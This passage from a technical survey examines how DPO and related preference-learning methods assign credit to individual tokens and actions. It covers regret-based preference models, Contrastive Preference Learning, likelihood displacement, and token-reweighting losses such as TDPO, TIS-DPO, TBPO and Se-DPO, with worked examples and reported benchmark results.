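ProcessBench, which tests how well models locate errors in mathematical solutions, comes closer to measuring credit for individual steps. Nikulkov reports an average score of 43.2 for an implicit reward model trained on whether final answers were correct. This is close to the smoothed explicit model's 44.9 but well below the 78.3 of the model trained on labelled steps. The implicit model scored 72.1 on school mathematics, against 87.3 for the step-trained model, but only 28.0 on olympiad problems, against 74.3.

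An even finer test inserts an error at a known token and checks whether the reward drops there. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this on school mathematics problems, though with a reward learned from expert solutions, not with DPO. It used the largest drop between neighbouring tokens to predict the error's location, then measured how often the prediction was within one token of the inserted error and how often it was within seven. Both rates were significantly above chance. In one example, the reward also stayed low on later tokens, whereas an exact advantage would drop at the error and then return to about zero.

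The published examples of DPO's token rewards are less favourable than the Reddit summaries. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. The DPO model gave large rewards to line breaks in both solutions and little weight to important figures such as "$7" and "$133". *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares token rewards on one held-out pair and concludes that DPO is imprecise at the token level. Both works use these examples to introduce a competing method.

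Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a poorly trained policy can give a high probability to a mistake. This is incomplete, because a mistake gets a log-ratio of zero if both policies give it the same probability. The other is that dividing by the reference policy's probability can produce extreme values. This fits the limits derived above, since only tokens with a low probability under the reference policy can get large rewards.

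Low credit for an important figure isn't always an error either. If earlier steps make "$133" almost certain, the value changed at those steps, and the figure itself should get almost no credit. High rewards for line breaks are harder to explain this way. A line break can matter if it commits the model to a better layout, but large rewards in both solutions look more like a formatting habit than a judgement about the mathematics. This would fit Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit reward models rely more on superficial token features than explicit ones do.

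Chen and colleagues also used the DPO rewards to train new policies. On mathematics, these rewards worked slightly better than a whole-response score when the training algorithm was PPO, and slightly worse when it was a simpler one.

A clearer failure comes from turning questions into database queries. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, sampled queries from a fine-tuned model, ran them on the databases, and paired correct queries with incorrect ones. After DPO, the share of queries that could not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one of these failed queries, the implicit reward was exceptionally high for a wrong token that never appeared in the training data. Because no comparison had constrained that token directly, its probability could rise as a side effect of updates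 to other tokens.

During the same training, the average implicit reward of the model's own queries kept rising after their accuracy started to fall. The average implicit reward of a policy's own responses is, by definition, β times its divergence from the reference policy, so the rise shows mainly that the policy was still moving away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues instead interpret it as the model overrating its output. When they trained on solutions with written-out reasoning before each query, the average levelled off along with accuracy, and the share of queries that could not run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%.

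Token credit can also change considerably during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) found only limited overlap between the 20% of tokens with the largest implicit rewards partway through training and the top 20% at the end.

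## Crediting actions by regret in robotics and other control tasks

People who compare chatbot replies usually see two complete replies to the same prompt. In robotics, people often compare short clips that start in different places and stop before the robot finishes its task. It then matters whether they judge a clip by the reward collected in it or by how well the robot acted, because the two can give different rankings.

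### Two models of what people compare

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward collected in each clip, $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$, known as its partial return.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead. An action's regret is the value of acting optimally from that point minus the value of taking this action first and acting optimally afterwards. This is its optimal advantage with the sign reversed, so

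$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t), \qquad P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1).$$

If every action has a predictable result, the values in the middle of a clip cancel, so the clip's regret is the value at the start minus both the reward collected and the value at the end.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor four steps from the exit, and each step gives a reward of -1. In one clip the robot takes two steps towards the exit, and in another it takes two steps away.

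| Clip | Reward collected | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the exit | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the exit | −2 | −4 | −6 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people choose each clip half the time, while the regret model predicts that 98% choose the first. The partial-return model gives every step −1, so reinforcement learning is still needed to find which steps lead to the exit. The regret model gives 0 to each step towards the exit and −2 to each step away.

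According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the two models agree when both clips start in the same state, both run to the end of the task, and every action has a predictable result. Most robot clips don't meet all three conditions, but complete replies to one prompt do, so DPO could be derived without choosing between the models.

### Evidence from human judgements

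Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited online. The task was to drive a delivery van across a 10-by-10 grid, with a reward of 50 for reaching the destination, a penalty of 50 for hitting a sheep, and small penalties and bonuses along the way. Participants first learned these rules as amounts of money and practised driving, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

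The regret model predicted these choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means they typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The difference is modest, but a second test also favored the regret model. Among pairs with the same difference in collected reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started.

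The researchers then learned reward functions from subsets of the data. With 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model did. With 181 or more, both models always led to one. Some of the comparisons were included only to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving when they were left out.

This is one small task with predictable movement, and the participants knew the exact rewards. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. The researchers made the best route hard to see from most positions, so conditions for judging regret weren't ideal.

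Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the best policies, whereas those based on partial return sometimes can't. In the corridor, adding 2 to every step's reward changes it from -1 to 1, so the robot should now avoid the exit. This changes regret's predictions because the best action is different, but it doesn't change partial return's predictions for equally long clips.

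However, learning a reward from regret is difficult because the optimal values depend on the reward and change each time training adjusts it. Knox and colleagues approximated these values using a set of policies prepared in advance and a reward that was linear in known features.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models, using negative regret as the score and an update similar to DPO's. For complete replies to the same prompt, the regret model above makes the same predictions as partial return, so any benefit in that case must come from measuring regret differently.

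### Using an advantage as a reward

If people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return, the "reward" model learns advantages. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when reinforcement learning then maximises those advantages.

Using exact advantages as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so no sequence of actions can beat always choosing the best one. This is the reward shaping described earlier, with the optimal value as the potential. It also makes learning faster, since the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward. In tests on 100 grid tasks, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward.

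Reinforcement learning is unnecessary here, because the policy could pick the action with the highest advantage. It can also cause failures, because the learned advantages can all be off by the same constant. Suppose training adds 1.5 to every advantage in the corridor. A step towards the exit now scores +1.5 and a step away −0.5, so a robot can gain 1 per round trip by stepping back and forth forever instead of leaving. A robot that always picks the highest-scoring action still walks to the exit.

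Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 experiments on small grids to compare the two uses of the learned numbers. Performance differed in 75 of them, and in 73 of those the difference went in the direction they had predicted from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. Letting clips continue past the end of the task, with the true reward there set to zero, brought the best score in each state closer to zero but didn't remove the problem.

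They interpret chatbot training similarly. Developers normally train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, as if the conversation ended there. This looks short-sighted if the score is a reward, but it is correct if raters already consider where the reply will lead, because the score is then an advantage. The training procedure is the same under either interpretation.

### Inverse Preference Learning

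Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, keep the partial-return assumption but remove the reward model. They train a network for the action-value $Q$ and calculate the reward from it by reversing the Bellman equation:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where γ is the discount factor and the average is over possible next states. In the corridor without discounting, a step towards the exit has an action-value of −4 and leads to a state worth −3, so its implicit reward is −1. A step away has an action-value of −6 and leads to a state worth −5, which again gives −1. The rewards are equal, but the action-values show which step is better.

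Training alternates between adjusting $Q$, so that these implicit rewards predict people's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula, and updating $V$, so that it approaches the value of the best policy. It then extracts a policy from $Q$ and $V$. The method therefore still must pass value backwards from later states to earlier ones, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. It also penalises large implicit rewards, because otherwise they can drift upwards without changing any prediction. On one hopping task, removing this penalty cut the score from 73.6 to 10.4.

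Hejna and Sadigh used the human comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected for their Preference Transformer. These comparisons covered four locomotion and four robot-arm datasets. All the methods learned from fixed recordings with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL). The table shows the methods' average scores.

| Source of reward | Locomotion | Robot arm | Parameters |
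|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless reward model, as run by Kim and colleagues | 62.4 | 72.8 | |
| Preference Transformer | 83.7 | 74.7 | 2.9 million |
| Memoryless reward model, as run by Hejna and Sadigh | 87.8 | 79.7 | 348,000 |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 79.1 | 79.3 | 279,000 |
| True reward | 84.4 | 78.6 | |

The largest difference is between two versions of the same explicit method, a memoryless reward model. Hejna and Sadigh tuned their version carefully and trained it on random sub-sections of each clip. It then beat the Preference Transformer on average, so part of the transformer's earlier advantage probably came from a weak baseline. Inverse Preference Learning matched the tuned model on the robot arm but trailed it in locomotion, mostly because of one hopping dataset. Its results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2.

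They also varied the number of comparisons on five simulated robot-arm tasks, this time with a program making the choices. Average success rates were as follows.

| Comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 44.0% | 48.1% | 46.3% | 60.3% |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 40.7% | 48.9% | 55.1% | 62.6% |

The gap at 2,000 comes mainly from two tasks on which the explicit method's results varied widely between runs. Removing the reward model didn't consistently reduce the data needed. Hejna and Sadigh also note that training is sometimes less stable than it is with a fixed reward, because the implicit reward and the policy both keep changing.

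### Contrastive Preference Learning

The regret model allows a more direct method. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, add a bonus for randomness to the reward, with a coefficient α. The best policy's log-probabilities are then its advantages:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

Putting this into the regret model, with a discount factor, gives the loss

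$$-\ln \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\Big),$$

where + marks the preferred clip and − the rejected one. Training needs only the policy, with no reward model, value network or reinforcement learning.

Suppose the policy in the corridor steps towards the exit 88% of the time. With α = 1, its implicit advantage is ln 0.88 = −0.13 for a step towards the exit and ln 0.12 = −2.12 for a step away. Over two steps the difference adds up to about 4, so the loss implies a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip. As in DPO, a single update gives every action in a clip the same coefficient, apart from discounting.

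DPO is the special case in which a complete reply is a single action, after which the task ends. The reply's advantage is its reward minus the value of the prompt, and that value cancels as before. Replacing the randomness bonus with a penalty for leaving a reference policy turns the log-probabilities into log-ratios, which gives the DPO loss. With several steps per clip, the same change gives a multi-step version of DPO. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) starts from this version.

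The multi-step version doesn't need clips to share a starting point or reach the end of the task, but it assumes people judge clips by regret. If they judge by partial return, the values at the start and end of each clip don't cancel, and the policy's log-ratios cannot in general match people's choices.

The loss also doesn't constrain actions that appear in no comparison. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, of which people compare only the first two and like them equally. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fit perfectly, but so do 10%, 10% and 80%, which would make the robot mostly take an action nobody has judged. The researchers therefore multiply the rejected clip's sum by a factor below one, which favours policies that give the recorded actions high probability. They also first train the policy to imitate the recordings.

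The main experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks. The recordings came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and each clip had 64 steps. A program labelled the clips by regret, which it estimated using an expert policy. One baseline imitated the preferred clips, and the other fitted an explicit reward model and then ran IQL. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Data | Imitation | Explicit reward and IQL | Contrastive Preference Learning |
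|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 clips, every pair compared, numerical input | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| 2,500 clips, every pair compared, images | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| 20,000 clips, 10,000 comparisons, numerical input | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| 20,000 clips, 10,000 comparisons, images | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

The advantage is clearest when a program compares every pair of clips, which takes about 3.1 million comparisons for 2,500 clips. With images and 10,000 comparisons, a more realistic amount of labelling, the two methods perform about equally well. Hejna and colleagues suggest that comparing each clip with more of the others gives more informative contrasts. The explicit model sometimes got worse with extra comparisons, apparently because its settings were tuned for fewer and it no longer fitted them well.

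The labels followed the regret model exactly, which suits the contrastive method. The explicit baseline assumed partial return and so learned advantages as rewards, though this alone shouldn't change the best policy. The contrastive method's saving in computation doesn't depend on the labels. With images, it trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the baseline, and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

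### When the environment is random

A robot's wheels may slip, and a chatbot's user may reply in an unexpected way. As with the search-engine results discussed earlier, the reward from an action plus the change in value that follows then includes luck:

$$r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) = A^*(s_t,a_t) + \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the difference between what happened and what was expected on average. It is always zero in text generation without outside input. In other settings it doesn't cancel from the sum, so the earlier result about log-ratios no longer holds exactly.

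Knox and colleagues illustrate the effect of luck with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it is right even when it loses. Someone who judges by outcome ranks winning first, the safe action second and losing last. They would give the same ranking if the prize were only 9, which would make the gamble a mistake. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

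Changing the two-token example shows how luck affects direct training. Suppose the policy writes only A or B, and an outside user then adds g or b with equal chance. A followed by g still has a reward of 2.20 and everything else has 0, so A's average reward is 1.10. With β = 1, the best policy writes A 75% of the time. Annotators who judge the outcome prefer A to B in 90% of comparisons when g follows A and in 50% when b follows A, or 70% on average. DPO can adjust only the probability of A, so it learns to write A 70% of the time, and more data won't correct this. If g followed only one time in five but A followed by g had a reward of 5, the best policy would write A 73% of the time and DPO's policy would write it 60% of the time.

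An explicit reward model can avoid this error because its input includes the user's reply, so it can score the two outcomes separately. Reinforcement learning then averages the scores over many conversations, but this requires new conversations during training, which Rafailov and colleagues consider generally impossible with human users. Contrastive Preference Learning with a reference policy would also find the best policy, but only if annotators ignored luck and judged the choice of A itself. Inverse Preference Learning subtracts the average value of the next state, which in principle removes luck from that value. But recordings often contain only one next state for each action, and using its value in place of the average reintroduces luck.

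It therefore matters whether people discount luck, but the delivery experiment couldn't test this because the van always moved as directed. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on the instructions they are given and how the comparison is presented.

Developers of multi-turn agents already use DPO in random environments. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) adds up the log-ratios of the agent's own tokens over all turns and leaves out text from the environment. This avoids training the agent to predict its environment, but luck still affects the outcome. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) also compares pairs that branch at a single decision. Starting from the same history, the agent uses a stored skill in one continuation and skips it in the other, and a rule based on success and efficiency picks the better continuation. Training then adjusts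 only the agent's tokens in the first few turns after the branch. Earlier actions get no credit or blame from such a pair, and luck in later turns can still decide which continuation wins.

In robotics, *Kairos* (2026) uses a DPO-style loss on pairs built from failures, collisions and recoveries in matched situations. Matching makes the starting values similar, so a difference between two recordings is more likely to reflect what the robot did.

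## When direct training credits the wrong tokens, and losses that reweight them

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses it is meant to make more likely. Several research groups reported in 2024 that the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses can fall together during training, with the rejected ones falling faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, but not if they are much worse.

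This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. Suppose an annotator prefers Ag to Ab in the two-token example, and training lowers Ag from 25% to 10% and Ab from 25% to 1%. The gap is then ln 10, or 2.30, so with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. The policy now starts with B 89% of the time, even though no comparison favoured B.

If the policy had a separate logit for each response, the update would always make the preferred response Ag more likely, because it would raise Ag's logit, lower that of the rejected response Ab and leave the others alone. In a real network, responses share parameters, so lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the preferred one.

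### Pairs that are nearly identical

According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to pairs that differ in only a few tokens. For example, two solutions to a maths problem might differ in one digit. As explained earlier, DPO's updates cancel exactly on the text before that digit, but they don't fully cancel on the digit or the text after it.

Training raises or lowers a token's logit in proportion to one minus its current probability. Suppose the next word has a probability of 90% after the right digit and 80% after the wrong one. The preferred response then pushes the word's logit up by 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down by 0.2. If the network represents the two texts almost identically, both pushes act on nearly the same logit, for a net change of −0.1. The word becomes less likely in the preferred response because of the wrong digit in the rejected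 one, even though there was nothing wrong with the word itself.

### Overlap in the network's representations

Razin and colleagues show that displacement can happen even with short responses and little data. They gave models statements to agree or disagree with in a single token, fine-tuned them on the preferred tokens, and then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

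| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

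When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to other spellings of the preferred token, such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, much of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

The explanation is in the last layer, which has a vector for every token. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the hidden representation of the text. DPO moves the hidden representation along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Anything the two vectors share cancels out, including the negative meaning of "No" and "Never".

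Suppose the vectors are (−3, 1) for No, (−3, −1) for Never and (3, 2) for Yes, where the first number encodes the meaning. The hidden representation moves in the direction (0, 2), which changes the logits by +2 for No, −2 for Never and +4 for Yes. If the policy currently gives these tokens probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, the average change weighted by probability is 2.2. No's logit rises by less than that, so No loses probability while Yes gains. Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which pushes No's probability up, so whether it falls overall depends on which effect is larger.

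For longer responses, the overlap between the hidden representations matters too. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden representations at every position of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

A high score means the update from the rejected response overlaps strongly with the representations that support the preferred one. The derivation treats hidden representations as freely adjustable and describes only the immediate effect of an update, so it had to be tested on real networks.

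The researchers ranked the pairs in two standard preference datasets by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On the UltraFeedback data, preferred responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Where they lost probability, a higher score always meant a larger loss. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a measure, didn't predict the outcome. Both teams attribute the loss to similarity between the two responses in a pair, but responses that share few words can still have similar representations, and edit distance can miss this.

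The score may work partly because it reflects the length of the rejected response. For Llama 3 8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden representations were positive, so a long rejected response tends to have a high score.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement had serious effects when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred over a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. Since the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

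After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. It fell similarly on held-out requests. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain this, because the training data only rewarded refusing. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another lowered the probability of both, and the models complied with unsafe requests more often instead.

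Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement usually does this much damage. When many replies are acceptable, the probability may move to another good reply. In maths only a few answers are correct, so almost any displacement hurts, which may help explain the drop in maths scores after DPO.

### Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first

Rafailov and colleagues offer a different explanation in *From r to Q*. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference policy. For responses sampled from the reference policy, the average implicit reward is

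$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

The average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference policy is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. If the reference policy reproduces the distribution of preferred responses, their average log-ratio therefore has to fall.

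The average log-ratio of the preferred responses can fall even when the policy improves. If annotators compare every pair in the two-token example equally often, Ag makes up 45% of the preferred responses and each of the others makes up 18.3%. The others appear because one response has to win each comparison, even when both are poor. If the reference policy has these same probabilities and β = 1, the best policy raises Ag to 88% and lowers each of the others to 4%. The average log-ratio then falls from 0 to −0.54, although Ag, the best response, is almost twice as likely.

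In an experiment on Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell when DPO followed fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero. On a robot bin-picking task, the values from Contrastive Preference Learning also fell with prior fine-tuning, but they rose without it.

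But Razin and colleagues found displacement in models without this fine-tuning too, so the fine-tuning isn't necessary for it. The equation also doesn't determine where the probability goes. When Llama gives Yes a probability of 99%, Yes has almost no room to rise, but training could have widened the gap by lowering the probability of No without changing that of Yes. The fall in Yes to 3% must have another cause, such as overlapping representations.

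Ren and Sutherland (2024) suggested that pushing down a rejected response moves probability mainly to responses that are already likely. Razin and colleagues prove that, in the simplified model Ren and Sutherland analysed, this effect can't cause displacement by itself, because the upward push on the preferred response always outweighs it.

### Keeping the preferred response likely

One remedy adds a multiple of $-\ln \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ to the DPO loss, which directly rewards the policy for keeping the preferred response likely. When Ag is preferred to Ab, the added term also reinforces A, which DPO alone neither credits nor blames. But it reinforces every token in the preferred response equally, including any mistakes. Pal and colleagues proposed a loss with a similar purpose.

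In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant reply tended to score low, so a developer with refusal labels could probably get some of the benefit by selecting those pairs directly. DPO caused no displacement on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models.

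These remedies change the data or treat the whole preferred response alike. Token-level losses instead change how much each token counts.

### TDPO and a correction at every token

Zeng and colleagues introduced token-level direct preference optimization (TDPO) in 2024. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, describe its objective, which weighs each token's advantage under the reference policy against a divergence penalty at that position. Its solution gives each token the score

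$$\hat A_t = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

TDPO sums these scores over each response and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. Each log-ratio still has a weight of one, but the divergence term shifts the scores so that they average zero over the tokens the reference policy might write.

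In the two-token example, a policy that fits the comparisons exactly scores A at +0.55, g at +1.10 and b at −1.10. These scores match the exact advantages calculated earlier for PPO. But the policy writes A only 75% of the time, compared with 83% for the best policy, because TDPO values A by what the reference policy would write next. As a result, it writes Ag 67.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the best policy.

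Exact scores in an ideal case don't guarantee correct credit in a trained model. The later comparisons with other methods measure only response quality, on which TDPO is sometimes better than DPO and sometimes worse.

### TIS-DPO and weights from contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, start from the observation that a preferred response can contain poor tokens, which DPO reinforces along with the good ones. They multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight:

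$$-\ln \sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t^+ \hat r_t^+ - \sum_t w_t^- \hat r_t^-\Big).$$

The full loss also includes weighted divergence terms like TDPO's, but removing them made little difference.

The weights come from two contrasting models, $\pi_{\text{good}}$ and $\pi_{\text{bad}}$. The log-ratio $\ln(\pi_{\text{good}}/\pi_{\text{bad}})$ estimates a token's reward, which the method limits to between −0.5 and 1.5. In a preferred response, the weight is $e$ raised to this estimate, so tokens with higher estimated rewards count more. In a rejected response, the exponent's sign is reversed, so tokens with lower estimated rewards count more.

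Liu and colleagues tried three ways to get the contrasting models. They prompted one model to act as either a harmless or a harmful assistant, fine-tuned separate models on preferred and rejected responses, and ran DPO once with the normal labels and once with the labels swapped.

In the two-token example, an ideal DPO model with β = 1 writes A 83.3% of the time if trained on normal labels and 35.7% of the time if trained on swapped labels. When Ag is preferred to Ab, A then gets a weight of 2.33 in Ag and 0.43 in Ab, while g gets 4.48 and b gets 1.65. The upward push on A in Ag no longer cancels with the downward push in Ab, so A receives positive credit, which DPO can't give it from this pair.

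The table shows how often a safety classifier labeled Llama 2 7B's replies safe after the model was trained on each of two datasets. The test prompts were designed to provoke harmful replies.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% |
| PPO | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| TDPO | 75.9% | 55.9% |
| TIS-DPO, weights from prompts | 75.9% | 55.9% |
| TIS-DPO, weights from fine-tuning | 89.6% | 81.4% |
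| TIS-DPO, weights from DPO | 96.7% | 92.6% |

Helpfulness hardly changed on the first dataset. TDPO and the prompt-based version have the same reported values here and on three other measures for both datasets, so one set of results may be a copying error.

With all weights equal to one, the share of safe replies on the first dataset was 74.9%, so the gain comes from the weights. With random weights it fell to 21%, but this is a poor test of whether the estimated weights are on the right tokens. Liu and colleagues say the random weights lay between the two limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If they drew them evenly from that range, a quarter were negative and pushed tokens the wrong way. Shuffling the estimated weights within each response would have been a better test. Weights can reach 4.48 in preferred responses but only 1.65 in rejected ones, so some of the gain could come from a stronger overall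 push on preferred responses.

Liu and colleagues also report that the reward of preferred summaries rose during training with their method but fell under DPO. However, their measure of reward includes the token weights, so it can rise even as the response becomes less likely. For example, if two tokens have log-ratios of +0.5 and −1 and weights of 4 and 0.6, the weighted sum is +1.4 but the unweighted sum is −0.5.

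The only direct evidence about credit is one colour-coded example, a request for help using stolen customer data. With some noise, the weights were high for words about safety in the preferred reply and for words promoting the misuse in the rejected one. This is encouraging, but one example can't show how often the weights are right.

### TBPO and comparisons at every position

Nguyen and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry formula at every position in their method, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO). It compares the next token of the preferred response with the token at the same position in the rejected response. In its simplest form, the loss is the average of $-\ln \sigma(\Delta_t)$ over positions, with

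$$\Delta_t = \hat r_t^+ - \hat r_t^- + c(s_t^+) - c(s_t^-).$$

Each position has its own σ term, so tokens in the same response can receive different coefficients. The experiments use a variant in which the push on a pair of tokens shrinks only to half its starting size as their gap grows.

The correction $c(s)$ is necessary because the two tokens follow different text. One version, TBPO-Q, estimates it with a small added network, and the other, TBPO-A, uses the same divergence term as TDPO. When Ag is preferred to Bb, the expected reward at the second position is 2.20 higher for g after A than for b after B, but 1.61 of that gap comes from A being the better opening. With the correction in TBPO-Q, the log-ratios of g and b need to differ by only 0.59. Without it, they would have to differ by the full 2.20. Since the log-ratio of g can't exceed 0.69, the policy would have to write b after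 B at most 11% of the time, even though both endings are equally good after B.

The loss provably recovers the best policy for TDPO's objective if preferences follow this token-level model. But annotators compare whole responses, and the model treats their choice as if the preferred response had won at every position. If two responses of two tokens each are equally good throughout, the model's formula gives each a 25% chance of beating the other. The method also ignores everything after the end of the shorter response, so a decisive token there gets no direct credit.

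Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The last column gives training times on the same hardware.

| Method | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 | 74.2 | 1 h 52 min |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 | 75.1 | 2 h 29 min |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 | 75.1 | 5 h 40 min |
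| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 | 78.9 | 2 h 52 min |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 | 2 h 38 min |

Setting the correction to zero lowered Llama's average to 68.4, still above the other methods' averages. TIS-DPO's large advantage on safety prompts doesn't carry over to these benchmarks.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to better early decisions. In their example, the TBPO model sets up the right equation at once, while a baseline model starts with a wrong subtraction and never recovers. This fits their explanation, but it only shows that the TBPO model gave a better answer. They don't test whether the method assigned more credit to the step that mattered.

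### Se-DPO and weights that change during training

TIS-DPO fixes its weights before the main training begins. *Se-DPO* uses the same weighted sum of log-ratios but recalculates the weights at every step. A small network sets each token's weight based on the size of the token's current implicit reward and the reference policy's uncertainty at that position. The weights average one within each response, and for roughly the first 4% of training they all equal one.

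The argument for updating is that token credit shifts during training, as mentioned earlier. In an ordinary DPO run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the top fifth of tokens early in training had a 56% overlap with the top fifth late in training. In a separate run, the overlap between early and final checkpoints was only 33.6% for the weights that Se-DPO learned. Choosing tokens at random would give 20%.

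This shows that early weights go out of date, but not that the final ones are correct. The researchers also emphasise that the ranking of tokens steadily approaches the final ranking, but this would happen even if training converged on the wrong tokens.

The form of the weights comes from asking how to reduce noise in the gap between two responses without reducing the signal. The derivation weights each token by the size of its true reward divided by the variance of its noise. Neither quantity is observable, so the method substitutes the policy's implicit reward for the first and the reference policy's uncertainty for the second. Using the implicit reward is circular, since a token with a large implicit reward gets a large weight whether or not that reward is accurate. Training also adjusts the small network to lower the preference loss rather than to reduce noise, so the derivation doesn't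 guarantee that the network learns these weights.

On Llama 3 8B, Se-DPO produced better chat replies but did worse on another test. The "frozen weights" row uses weights calculated once, at the end of the starting phase.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
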